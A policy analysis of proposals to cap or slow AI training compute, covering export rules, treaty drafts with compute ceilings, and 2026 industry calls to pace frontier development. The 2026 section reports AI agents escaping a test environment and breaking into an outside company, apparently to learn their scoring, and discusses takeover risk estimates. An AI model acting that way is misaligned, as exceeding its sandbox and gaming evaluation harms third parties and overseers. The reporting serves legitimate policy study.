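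Most of these criticisms count more against a growth cap than against a threshold. If a threshold misses a dangerous small model, the government lacks a report on it. If it catches a harmless large one, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. A cap would delay the harmless large model by a year or more but allow the dangerous small one.

### How many models cross a fixed line

According to the Carnegie analysis of SB 53, outside analysts thought in October 2025 that only a few models had taken more than 10²⁶ operations, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI. Mondaq's article, from July 2026 or later, still puts the number at a handful but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Those projections imply that the number of models would grow nearly 1.9x a year from 2027 to 2030.

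Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning made a more detailed forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). They expected 45 to 148 models above 10²⁶ by the end of 2028, and 103 to 306 above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, with 90% confidence in each range. The number of new models crossing a fixed threshold rises each year, so the work of checking them keeps growing.

The paper also forecasts the effect of a moving threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. This threshold would cover only about 14 to 16 new models a year between 2025 and 2028, which would be much easier for a regulator with a fixed staff to handle. But it would stop covering models as capable as the ones that worried people a few years earlier, even though those models would by then be cheaper to build and more people would have them.

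The revenue test reduces the problem in the American states, because a company's framework covers all the models it trains. A growth cap would hardly change the number of models above 10²⁶ operations. It would limit the largest training run while other developers kept crossing the threshold, so regulators would see more models of similar size and fewer very large ones.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

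Export law was the one area where the American government already had the power to refuse permission. In January 2025, in the last days of Biden's presidency, the Commerce Department used that power to limit quantities of AI computing. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely. China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could get almost none. The remaining countries, about 120, faced limits on how much they could buy.

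The basic limit for each country was the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips in total from 2025 to 2027, though Caputo describes it as a yearly allowance. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its limit. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips a year per buyer did not count toward the limit.

A company that met strict security standards could apply for a larger allowance of its own in each country, and this one did rise on a schedule:

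| By the end of | Chips allowed per approved company, per country | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 100,000 | |
| 2026 | About 270,000 | 2.7x |
| 2027 | About 320,000 | 1.2x |

The schedule looks a lot like a growth cap. It had a numerical limit, a start date and a yearly increase set in advance, and customs officers could enforce it. It was also strict. If the largest training systems grow 3.55x a year, a company starting with 100,000 chips would want about 1.26 million by the end of 2027, four times what the schedule allowed.

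But the rule counted the chips in a country, and a company could use them either to train models or to serve customers. Fifty thousand H100s at full capacity can do about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP in a month, enough to train a model past the American reporting threshold. An approved company's 320,000 could do about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, five times the largest training run that outsiders have estimated so far. If frontier training compute grew 5x a year, however, the largest run would reach about 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP two years after that estimated run, and a company confined to one of these countries would have fallen well behind.

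The rule did not limit training in the United States, where most of the leading companies already trained their models. American cloud companies with a general approval had to keep at least half of their AI computing in the United States and could put no more than 7% in any one restricted country. Because these limits were shares of each company's total, the totals could have grown indefinitely. The rule therefore limited how fast the restricted countries could catch up, and it was not meant to slow frontier AI development.

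Nvidia attacked the rule as soon as it appeared. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced it was rescinding the rule. The Commerce Department said it would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

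## Treaty and campaign proposals with scheduled compute limits, 2023 to 2025

Campaigners and researchers who wanted to limit frontier training mostly turned to treaties, because a rule in one country would leave rivals elsewhere unrestricted. The treaties they drafted between 2023 and 2025 are built around compute ceilings, which forbid any training run above a stated amount of compute. Most would put the ceiling well below the largest runs of the time, and several would lower it further as algorithms improved. A growth cap instead raises the permitted amount every year. *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a forum post from March 2023, seems to be the only public proposal from these years that gives a yearly growth factor. It would let the largest runs grow by about 58% a year.

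### Yudkowsky's falling ceiling

In TIME magazine, within days of the pause letter, which he had refused to sign, Yudkowsky called for a falling ceiling on training compute. The forum post *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* reproduces the main passages. He wanted governments to shut down all large training runs and the big chip clusters used for them, worldwide and indefinitely, with no exception for militaries. They would then put a ceiling on the compute anyone could use to train a model and "move it downward over the coming years" to compensate for better algorithms. He gave no starting amount or rate of decline.

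Eliezer Yudkowsky thought that making superhuman AI safe could easily take half as long as the more than sixty years the field had needed to reach its current abilities. Under his proposal, governments would track every graphics processor sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he wanted them to be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of war.

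Readers of the forum post argued mainly about the airstrikes. One, who also feared advanced AI, thought the plan made sense for someone who puts the chance of disaster above 99%, but that for anyone who puts it below 20%, bombing Chinese data centres would be more dangerous than the AI. Defenders replied that a country that openly broke the ban on biological weapons could also expect a response, possibly military. They pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected nuclear site in Syria in 2007 without starting a war.

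Another reader noted that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, so the examples are a poor guide to a conflict with China. If the United States and China both backed a ceiling, diplomacy and sanctions would probably be enough for most other countries. The threat of force would matter most if either country refused to join, which is also when carrying it out would be most dangerous.

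The article reached people who had never thought about the subject. One reader showed it to four friends outside the field. One wanted AI development to slow drastically until proper safety measures existed, and another agreed that safeguards were needed but found the article overwrought. It also came up at a White House press briefing.

### The open letter and the first full treaty

*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter from 2023, proposed a treaty with four parts. First, countries would uphold "thresholds" on the compute used to train any model and agree on a procedure for lowering them as algorithms improved. They would also set up a joint safety laboratory modelled on CERN, the European centre for particle physics, and a commission to monitor compliance. Finally, everyone would have access to safe models over the internet, which would give countries less reason to race.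 The letter does not specify a figure for the thresholds, and it is unclear whether crossing one would be banned or would only bring closer supervision.

Andrea Miotti, who worked at Conjecture and the campaign group ControlAI, supplied the figures. In October, *Taking control* (Miotti, 2023) recommended a global compute cap and an international consortium that would put advanced AI under democratic oversight. A month later, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), written with help from the policy researcher Akash Wasil, set out the cap in fourteen articles.

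Under the treaty, countries would ban any AI system above a "Moratorium Threshold" of 10²⁴ FLOP. Between 10²¹ FLOP and that threshold, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits and risk estimates. Countries would also ban human-level AI and superintelligence, regardless of how much compute they used.

The ban covers possession and use as well as development. Training GPT-4 had taken roughly twenty times the compute ceiling, and the treaty has no exception for existing models, so governments would have had to withdraw a product that millions of people were already using. This would have made it much harder to win support for the treaty than for a rule about future models.

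Governments would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ceiling. Miotti expected them to lower it, since dangerous systems would need less compute as algorithms improved. But the treaty has no formula for how far to lower it and no rule for what happens if the governments disagree. Wasil announced the draft in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* and invited others to describe the compute limits in more detail.

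The countries would also negotiate to create an international agency, which would take over adjusting the ceiling. The agency could lift the ban once it had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. Because it would research highly powerful AI itself, it might have an interest in judging the evidence compelling.

Under the treaty, countries would report the size and location of their large chip clusters and negotiate rules for letting in independent inspectors. They would practise stopping a training run as it crossed the ceiling, and would report suspected violators to the UN Security Council. Reporting violators would not work well against the United States and China, the countries most likely to build frontier models, because both can veto the Council's decisions. The treaty would take effect 60 days after a second country ratified it, and any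 country could leave with six months' notice.

### Why a ceiling has to fall

A fixed ceiling on raw compute allows more effective compute each year as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP must fall to 10²⁴ ÷ 3³, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP, after three years to keep effective compute constant.

The table compares this falling ceiling with a fixed one and with the limit in *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, which rises from 10²⁴ in 2022. The last column gives effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms, again assuming that algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year.

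| Limit on the largest run | 2025 | 2027 | 2030 | Effective compute allowed in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls 3x a year | 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 10²⁴ |
| Stays the same | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁴ | 2.4 × 10²⁶ |
| Rises 1.58x a year | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁵ | 4 × 10²⁵ | About 10²⁸ |

The three limits are close together in 2025 but about four orders of magnitude apart in effective compute by 2030. By then, even the fixed ceiling would allow about half the effective compute of the largest run outsiders have estimated (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP). The rising limit would allow about twenty times as much as that run, or less if some algorithmic progress counted against the limit, as the post's author wanted.

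The limits differ because they have different purposes. Supporters of a falling ceiling want to hold capability roughly still until researchers know how to make much stronger systems safe. The rising target allows capability to keep growing but is meant to make that growth slow enough for people to adapt. Which limit someone prefers depends largely on whether they think the next few generations of models could be catastrophic or expect them to be manageable.

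A timetable for lowering the ceiling would need a forecast of how fast algorithms improve, and nobody has a reliable one. If they improved 6x a year, the ceiling would have to reach 4.6 × 10²¹ after three years, eight times lower than the figure for 3x. Miotti's yearly reviews avoid committing to a wrong number. But if the governments can't agree, the ceiling stays where it is and, at 3x, becomes three times weaker each year. The rising limit goes up without anybody having to agree.

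A treaty could combine the two methods, with a ceiling that falls at a set rate unless the parties vote to change it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, worked roughly like this. Countries agreed on dates for cutting production and use, then met regularly and moved the cuts earlier. Unlike those chemicals, though, the most capable AI model has no substitute for a company that wants it.

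A falling ceiling also creates a larger compute overhang than a pause does. If companies kept buying chips at the same pace while the ceiling fell 3x a year, the gap between the largest training run they could do and the largest allowed would widen 15x a year, compared with 5x under a pause. After two years the gap would be 225x. The overhang objection was fairly weak against a six-month pause, but it is serious against a falling ceiling unless the restriction lasts or governments loosen it gradually.

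### Plans from campaign groups

*A Narrow Path*, which ControlAI published in 2024, proposes three phases. The measures in the first are meant to prevent anyone from developing superintelligence for twenty years. In the second, countries would build international institutions strong enough to survive rivalry between governments and attempts to cheat. In the third, researchers would develop a science of measuring intelligence and methods for building AI that people can control.

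The national part of the plan relies on regulators with some independence from politicians to license developers and limit AI that improves itself. This independence is hard to arrange in China, where the Communist Party supervises the regulators. If Chinese regulators approved whatever the leadership wanted, other countries would need to do their own checking.

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, proposed limits on running AI as well as training it. He argued that people should develop AI tools that stay under human control and should not build AI that combines high autonomy, broad ability and superhuman intelligence. He called for standard accounting of compute, hard caps on it, strict legal liability for the most dangerous systems, and rules that become tougher as risk increases. Chipmakers would build some of the limits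 into the hardware, much as phones have built-in security features.

An appendix on the essay's website, Keep the Future Human, gives an example with a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP for training. That is a thousand times Miotti's ceiling and twice the largest outside estimate for any training run. At 5x growth a year, developers would reach the ceiling about five months after that run, so the rule would affect the next generation of models but not existing ones.

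The example also limits running a model to 10²⁰ operations a second, roughly the output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at full speed. This would restrict how much compute a reasoning model can use on a problem, which a training ceiling doesn't limit. It would also stop a company from running a very large number of copies of one model at once, if regulators counted all the copies as one system.

In the example, the United States moves first by asking every company that is based there, does business there or uses American chips not to exceed the training limit. It then begins talks with other countries and warns them that it may lift its own pause if they don't follow. The threat works only if those countries fear an American race more than they want a chance to catch up. MIRI later estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

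### MIRI's draft agreement

That estimate comes from the most detailed treaty of the period. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, wrote fifteen articles with commentary for MIRI, where Yudkowsky works. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that halts the advance of general AI, possibly for decades, while people go on using today's models. The rules depend on the size of the training run:

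- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP.** Training is illegal, apart from exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
- **Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.** The developer hands over its code and gives inspectors access to its data. An American and a Chinese inspector must both approve the run in writing, at the site, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list.
- **Below 10²² FLOP.** Anyone may train without permission.
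- **Older models.** People may keep using models from before the agreement, but may not add more than 10²³ FLOP of further training to them.

The ban would start at less training compute than many existing models had used. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had used about 3 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low threshold because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous. They would have preferred to limit capability, but limited compute instead because a developer knows it before training.

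Such limits have precedents in arms control. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required the main naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. The naval treaty is the better parallel, because a compute ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would also make signatories give up something they already have.

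Miotti had chosen the same ceiling, 10²⁴ FLOP, two years earlier. If algorithms improved 3x a year in the meantime, a run of that size had about nine times as much effective compute in late 2025 as in late 2023, so Scher and colleagues' ceiling is looser than Miotti's.

Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips would have to be in a facility that the owner has declared and inspectors can visit. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Countries would have 120 days to register their clusters and would update the list at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 chips would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

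Smaller clusters are harder to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can easily find sites with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000, but are unsure about 1,000 and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. At the speed they assume, 100 hidden chips would reach the banned level in about four months. A strict ceiling is therefore harder to enforce than a loose one, as Shavit had also suggested in an inspection plan. A falling ceiling would become harder to enforce each year.

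### Freezing the algorithms as well

Scher and colleagues would deal with better algorithms mainly by trying to stop people from inventing them. They reason that without limits on research, algorithms would become three times as efficient each year, and the size of cluster that inspectors have to monitor would shrink at the same rate. A threshold of 16 chips would fall to about five after one year, fewer than two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would soon have to watch ordinary computers, which might be impossible and which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong.

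Algorithmic progress can also come in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimate that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, by itself cut the compute needed to reach a given level of performance by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. After such a discovery, a compute limit that follows a fixed schedule would immediately be too high.

The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would ban or control research into better ways of training general AI, more efficient AI chips, and methods for spreading training across many small sites. The last matters because any compute ceiling gives developers a reason to split a large run into pieces that each stay below it. Research on specific uses, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills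 to contribute to the restricted research. They would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services to monitor these researchers.

Restricting research on better algorithms is the most doubtful part of the plan. Chips are heavy and expensive, and few factories can make the best ones, but one person anywhere can think of a better algorithm. The American precedent is a 1946 law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone produces it, and the courts have never settled whether it violates free speech. The first researchers to build nuclear weapons worked mostly for governments, while most people who know how to train large models work for companies and universities, and much of what they know is already public.

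The ceiling would need to fall only if the research ban did not fully work. An international technical body would detect this from tests of the medium-sized models and could propose a lower ceiling. The United States and China would govern the body through a council on which each had a veto. The body's director could change the ceiling immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. As in Miotti's treaty, the ceiling would stay where it was if the two countries disagreed.

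The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that countries might lift it once researchers have a multi-year record of solving alignment problems, experts agree that their methods work for superintelligence, and a jointly monitored project exists to build it carefully. A country that wanted to leave would give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. If a country refused to join and tried to build superintelligence, members would start with export controls and sanctions and could eventually use force.

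### The proposals compared

The table covers the proposals built around a compute limit. It omits *A Narrow Path*, whose main goal is a ban on superintelligence for a fixed period.

| Proposal | Starting level | Direction | What prompts a change | Who decides | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* | No figure | Falls | Better algorithms | Governments | Tracking of chips, airstrikes as a last resort |
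| *Urging an International AI Treaty* | No figure | Falls | Better algorithms | Treaty members | A compliance commission |
| Miotti | 10²⁴ FLOP | Expected to fall | Yearly review | Treaty members, later an agency | Reports on hardware, inspections, the Security Council |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP, and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for use | Fixed in the example | Other countries refusing to join | The United States first, then international agreement | Law and built-in limits on chips |
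| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Stays unless revised | Tests showing that models are improving | The United States and China, each with a veto | Registered clusters, inspectors, sanctions, force |
| *The 0.2 OOMs/year target* | 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022 | Rises 1.58x a year until 2050 | The calendar | Nobody, once agreed | None of its own, as it is a shared goal |

A growth cap has to specify a growth factor, but none of the treaties sets a yearly rate at which the ceiling must fall. They set dates only for meetings and leave the size of each change to negotiation.

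### Objections to an international ceiling

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks safe AI development requires progress on safety, good evaluation of risks, and the ability to hold back. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he argues that safety work takes time, so developers need to be able to slow down when it falls behind. He thinks such restraint is worth preparing for but would be hard to make work internationally.

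Scher and colleagues accept the second half of this, and their own plan starts with preparation. In the first stages, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, exchange confidential information about their most important systems, and give notice of major training runs. The two countries would begin negotiating the ban on large runs only in the third stage, and it would take effect in the fourth. Scher and colleagues offer this as one possible path, and it includes steps that would be useful even without an agreed ceiling.

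They disagree with people who want to build the machinery now and use it later. They argue that once a model is dangerous simply to run, controlling training is no longer enough, and governments would have to monitor how everyone uses AI. Chips would also spread to more places in the meantime, and governments might build secret data centres. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also rejects keeping a shutdown in reserve, because the danger may not get much clearer before it is too late.

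Scher and colleagues' argument for acting quickly has become stronger since they made it, because AI now does a growing share of AI research. But the same trend weakens the case for their agreement, which leaves existing models running. In 2025 they wrote that existing models did not obviously seem able to speed up work on superintelligence. If today's models can, then by the proposal's own reasoning a limit on training is no longer enough.

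The blogger felipecalerof argues in *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* that pauses do not give people the most time at the capability levels where they need it. He prefers several layers of limits on the compute companies use for AI research and development, which regulators would adjust as conditions change, and a tax on the use of more capable models. This approach would cover the many small experiments that a cap on single training runs misses, but regulators would need to see far more of what a company does with its chips.

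Supporters of a shorter pause hope that AI itself could do much of the safety research. Scher and colleagues think that might work with far more caution than companies now show, but they consider it a gamble because early systems may not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones may not be trustworthy.

Critics in a LessWrong discussion of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* complained that the treaty has no exit plan. Some preferred "Plan A", which would develop superintelligence deliberately slowly under an international deal. One commenter replied that the treaty would create a body able to change the rules once developers produced credible safety cases, and that planning the exit in more detail now would be make-believe. Countries able to control the speed of development could also halt first and proceed slowly later,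 unless the world changed too much in the meantime.

That answer is reasonable about the rules, but it doesn't address the overhang. Years of chip purchases could make the first legal increase enormous, so the council would need to raise the ceiling in small steps, and a growth cap is one way to do that. The United States and China would also each have a veto over raising the ceiling, so either could keep the ban in place after the other thought it safe to end.

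The threat to freedom is harder to weigh. The agreement would require governments to track chips and monitor data centres and researchers, and a repressive government could abuse all three powers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence controlled by perhaps one to ten people would be a far greater danger to freedom. This persuades only readers who think that outcome is likely soon, since to everyone else the harm from surveillance is definite and the benefit is speculative.

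Some researchers look for a weaker agreement that governments might sign. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews the proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional treaty. Under it, developers could train above a compute threshold with strict outside oversight, and the overseers could halt the work if the risks were unacceptable. Karnofsky, who had doubts about partial pauses, wrote in *We're Not Ready* that if it were up to him, the whole world would pause.

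No government seems to have sponsored any of these treaties. In October 2025 tens of thousands of people signed a public statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could build it safely and strong public support for doing so. Governments had agreed on much less. In 2024 the United States and China accepted that people, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither country was worried enough about superintelligence to agree to a halt, and that the United States would lose its lead in AI under one.

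## The industry asks for a slower pace, June to October 2026

In the summer of 2026, leading AI companies began asking governments for a way to slow frontier development. Until then, most supporters of a slowdown had been campaigners and academics. Anthropic and OpenAI both published statements in June, and more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a letter in July. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a plan for "pacing the frontier". None of these gave a yearly rate for compute growth. The AI Futures Project, a research group, came closest to a workable limit in August, when it proposed restricting what companies do with their compute. By early October the Trump administration had responded with a voluntary accord that limits neither compute nor capability.

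### The June statements

In *When AI builds itself*, published on 4 June, Anthropic warned that AI systems might soon be able to design and build their own successors. Its model Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In March, the median estimate among 130 of its research staff was that they produced about four times as much with Anthropic's best model as they would without any AI. Anthropic suspected that the real gain was smaller.

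People still chose what to work on, and Claude was weaker at this. Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked its models what they would have done next. By April the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time. In another 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

Anthropic wanted the world to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. It expected to do so itself if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions. They would need to agree in advance on what would trigger a pause, what would end it and who would judge. Anthropic admitted that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and that earlier arms control systems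 took decades to build.

This was a call for the means to slow down, and it proposed no limit on compute or capability. But Anthropic explained how compute could become more important. If AI systems did all the research, the pace would depend entirely on how much compute they had and how quickly they found better algorithms. A company could then speed up by running more AI systems as researchers without training a larger model, so a cap on the largest training run would leave much of the problem unaddressed. A limit on all the compute a company uses for development, one possible reading of OpenAI's February 2023 sentence, would be more useful.

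OpenAI followed on 8 June. In *Built for broad benefit* (2026), Altman and Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, wanted an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed". Three years earlier, OpenAI had suggested limiting capability growth to a certain yearly rate. The new statement gave no rate and did not specify whether compute or capability should grow more slowly.

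It also confirmed that OpenAI was building an automated AI researcher and thought that AI might be doing a significant share of its research by March 2028. Altman and Pachocki argued that people would need such systems to make fast progress on alignment. On that view, a rule that stopped companies from automating research would also slow alignment work.

### The break-in and the July letter

In July OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models. METR later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how they were being scored. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace AI development to give society time to prepare, according to Axios' *AI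 labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of the leading companies published an open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported the number of signatures on the first day, and the total soon passed 1,200. Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, all signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

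The break-in had alarmed people inside the companies, but most signatories did not want to stop. "They don't want a pause," Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. They wanted the option of slowing down later, with outside support. The letter therefore does not ask for limits on compute or capability. It concerns AI research done by AI, a narrower subject than that of the 2023 pause letter, which would have stopped all training above GPT-4's level.

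Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this wording was the letter's main strength because people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or whether to slow down yet. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently need a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy signed too, but promised to fight to keep any pause from becoming permanent.

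The signatories were a small part of the workforce. According to one count that Mowshowitz quoted, they made up 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's on the evening of 28 July, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn. Senior people signed at a much higher rate. Almost nobody from Elon Musk's xAI signed.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI wrote that "at some point in the future" AI might speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. OpenAI had used nearly the same words about compute growth in February 2023, and had still not said how to tell when that point had come.

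Nate Soares of MIRI called the letter decent by the standards of 2024 but thought it understated the danger. He objected most to the promise of better security and oversight, because he doubts that either could hold back self-improving AI. Mowshowitz agreed that the letter was vague on purpose and defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many signatures.

The 2019 model by Askell and colleagues helps explain why companies wanted the government involved, because a government could punish any company that raced ahead and inspect the others. The letter asks for punishment and inspection only in general terms.

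### The AI Futures Project's four options

A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the widely read forecast *AI 2027*, tried to fill in the details. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four options that the American government could mostly adopt in order, starting with the simplest. The group had spent less than a week on the options and called them tentative.

| Option | What it limits | Suggested figure | Main weakness |
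|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All improvement of frontier models | 100% of compute goes to serving outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Shares of compute | Compute spent on making models more capable | At least 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety work | It slows progress most while models are still fairly weak |
| Older models for research | How good the AI systems that help with AI research can be | Models that finished training at least nine months ago | Auditors have to decide what counts as AI research |
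| Risk limits | The estimated danger from each company's work | For example, less than a 1% existential risk per month | It depends on the assessors' judgement |

Under the second option, a company could keep earning money by spending most of its compute running finished models for paying customers. Another quarter would go to safety research, an idea the AI Futures Project credits to Evan Hubinger. Regulators would find it hard to tell safety research from ordinary research, so companies would have to publish the code and results, with limited exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would therefore be paying for research that benefited its competitors. The AI Futures Project suggested starting this share at 5% and raising it once the rules worked.

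That leaves 5% for making models more capable. The AI Futures Project assumes the published safety work would help capability as much as another 5% would. Auditors with wide access inside each company would check the shares, and companies would have to promise not to train on their customers' data or buy data generated by other companies' AI.

However, limiting research to a fixed share of compute only delays its growth. If a company now spends 60% of its compute on improving its models and the rule cuts this to 5%, its research compute falls twelvefold. If its total compute grows 3.55x a year, the rate one earlier estimate gives for the largest training systems, the 5% will equal the old amount in about two years. Research compute will then grow as fast as it did before the rule.

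The AI Futures Project would deal with this by having the government measure capability, perhaps with Epoch AI's index, and adjust the shares when models improved too quickly. This comes closer than any earlier proposal to a working version of OpenAI's 2023 idea, because it pairs a measure of capability with something a regulator can control. But the project does not suggest how many points a year the index should be allowed to rise.

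The third option would delay companies' use of their new models for AI research. Epoch AI's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, so a nine-month delay would keep the models used for research about 10 points behind the frontier. If progress sped up, the same delay would create a larger gap and slow research more. People who doubt that AI will soon speed up its own development could also accept the rule, since they would expect it to slow research only slightly. The public would usually get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it for AI research.

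### Why risk limits rank highest

The AI Futures Project considers the fourth option the best because the group is concerned with danger, and the speed of progress is only a rough guide to that. Under this option, independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk from each company's work over a coming period. The government would combine their estimates and require the company to keep its risk below a limit.

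Most of the extra time from fixed compute shares comes while models are still fairly weak. The AI Futures Project thinks time is worth more later, when mistakes are more dangerous and better models can help with safety research. A risk limit also rewards precautions other than slowing down. If a model tried to make its successor loyal to itself, the company could lower its risk by withdrawing that model. Companies would have a reason to use safer methods even if these needed ten times as much compute.

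The example limit of 1% a month would still leave a high risk of an irreversible AI takeover. The proposal's scenario assumes that, at full speed, going from AI that can replace all a company's programmers to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything would take 18 months and carry a 75% chance of takeover. Risk limits might reduce that chance to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. If three companies each ran a separate 1% risk every month, their combined risk would be about 42% over 18 months, or about 60% if the slowdown stretched the same step to 30 months. The monthly limit would therefore need to become stricter as development slowed.

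American aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that its own figure is high by comparison. In 2023, Campos complained that nobody had stated how much risk was acceptable in company safety policies. The fourth option would require someone to state it, but the number would come from assessors who have no past AI takeovers to learn from.

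Companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and a hostile government could use the process to punish a company it disliked. A compute rule treats every frontier company alike and leaves less to argue about, so auditors can catch cheating more easily. The simpler compute rules therefore seem the better place to start. The AI Futures Project also recommends trying out a safety share of 5% to 20% now. It is confident that strict pacing should start by the time AI can replace a company's programmers, which its members' median estimates place between 2027 and 2030.

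It also argues that the United States could slow down alone for a while. Chinese developers learn from American models and algorithms, so it estimates that they would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. In 2025, MIRI had estimated about six months, and on either estimate a slowdown by the United States alone would have to be short.

### Whether Plan A limits compute growth

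For longer slowdowns, the AI Futures Project points to its own proposal for an international agreement, *AI 2040: Plan A*. By the group's description, the plan restricts how countries use their compute but does not limit how much they can add each year. Countries would alter AI chips so that they could run finished models but not train new ones. They would also make all AI research public and require developers to show that their work was safe.

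Chips could therefore pile up, and the AI Futures Project sees this compute overhang as a serious danger if the deal broke down. It proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which both sides would lose their chips. This is harsher than raising a limit gradually, and it would have to work in the kind of crisis where countries are least likely to cooperate.

### What happened when OpenAI paused

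On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It did so partly because of the break-in and partly because Astra, an upcoming model, looked capable of very serious cyberattacks. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement, and OpenAI restarted it ten days later.

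Meeting the new security standards caused long research delays. OpenAI also had to monitor its models more closely, which added about 20% to the compute those models used while running. These restrictions applied to particular kinds of work until the company put safeguards in place, which is how its safety framework was supposed to work. They did not limit how fast compute or capability could grow.

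In the week after OpenAI moved Astra into more secure systems on 7 August, the share of its chips working on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to company figures reported in The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. Chip use on other models rose by 17.2%, making up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that total use dropped by only about 2%. A rule that restricts one model or training run therefore leaves most of a company's research capacity free for other work. The AI Futures Project's compute shares would avoid this because they cover everything a company does.

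Anthropic also stopped some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pauses did not prevent new releases, and OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

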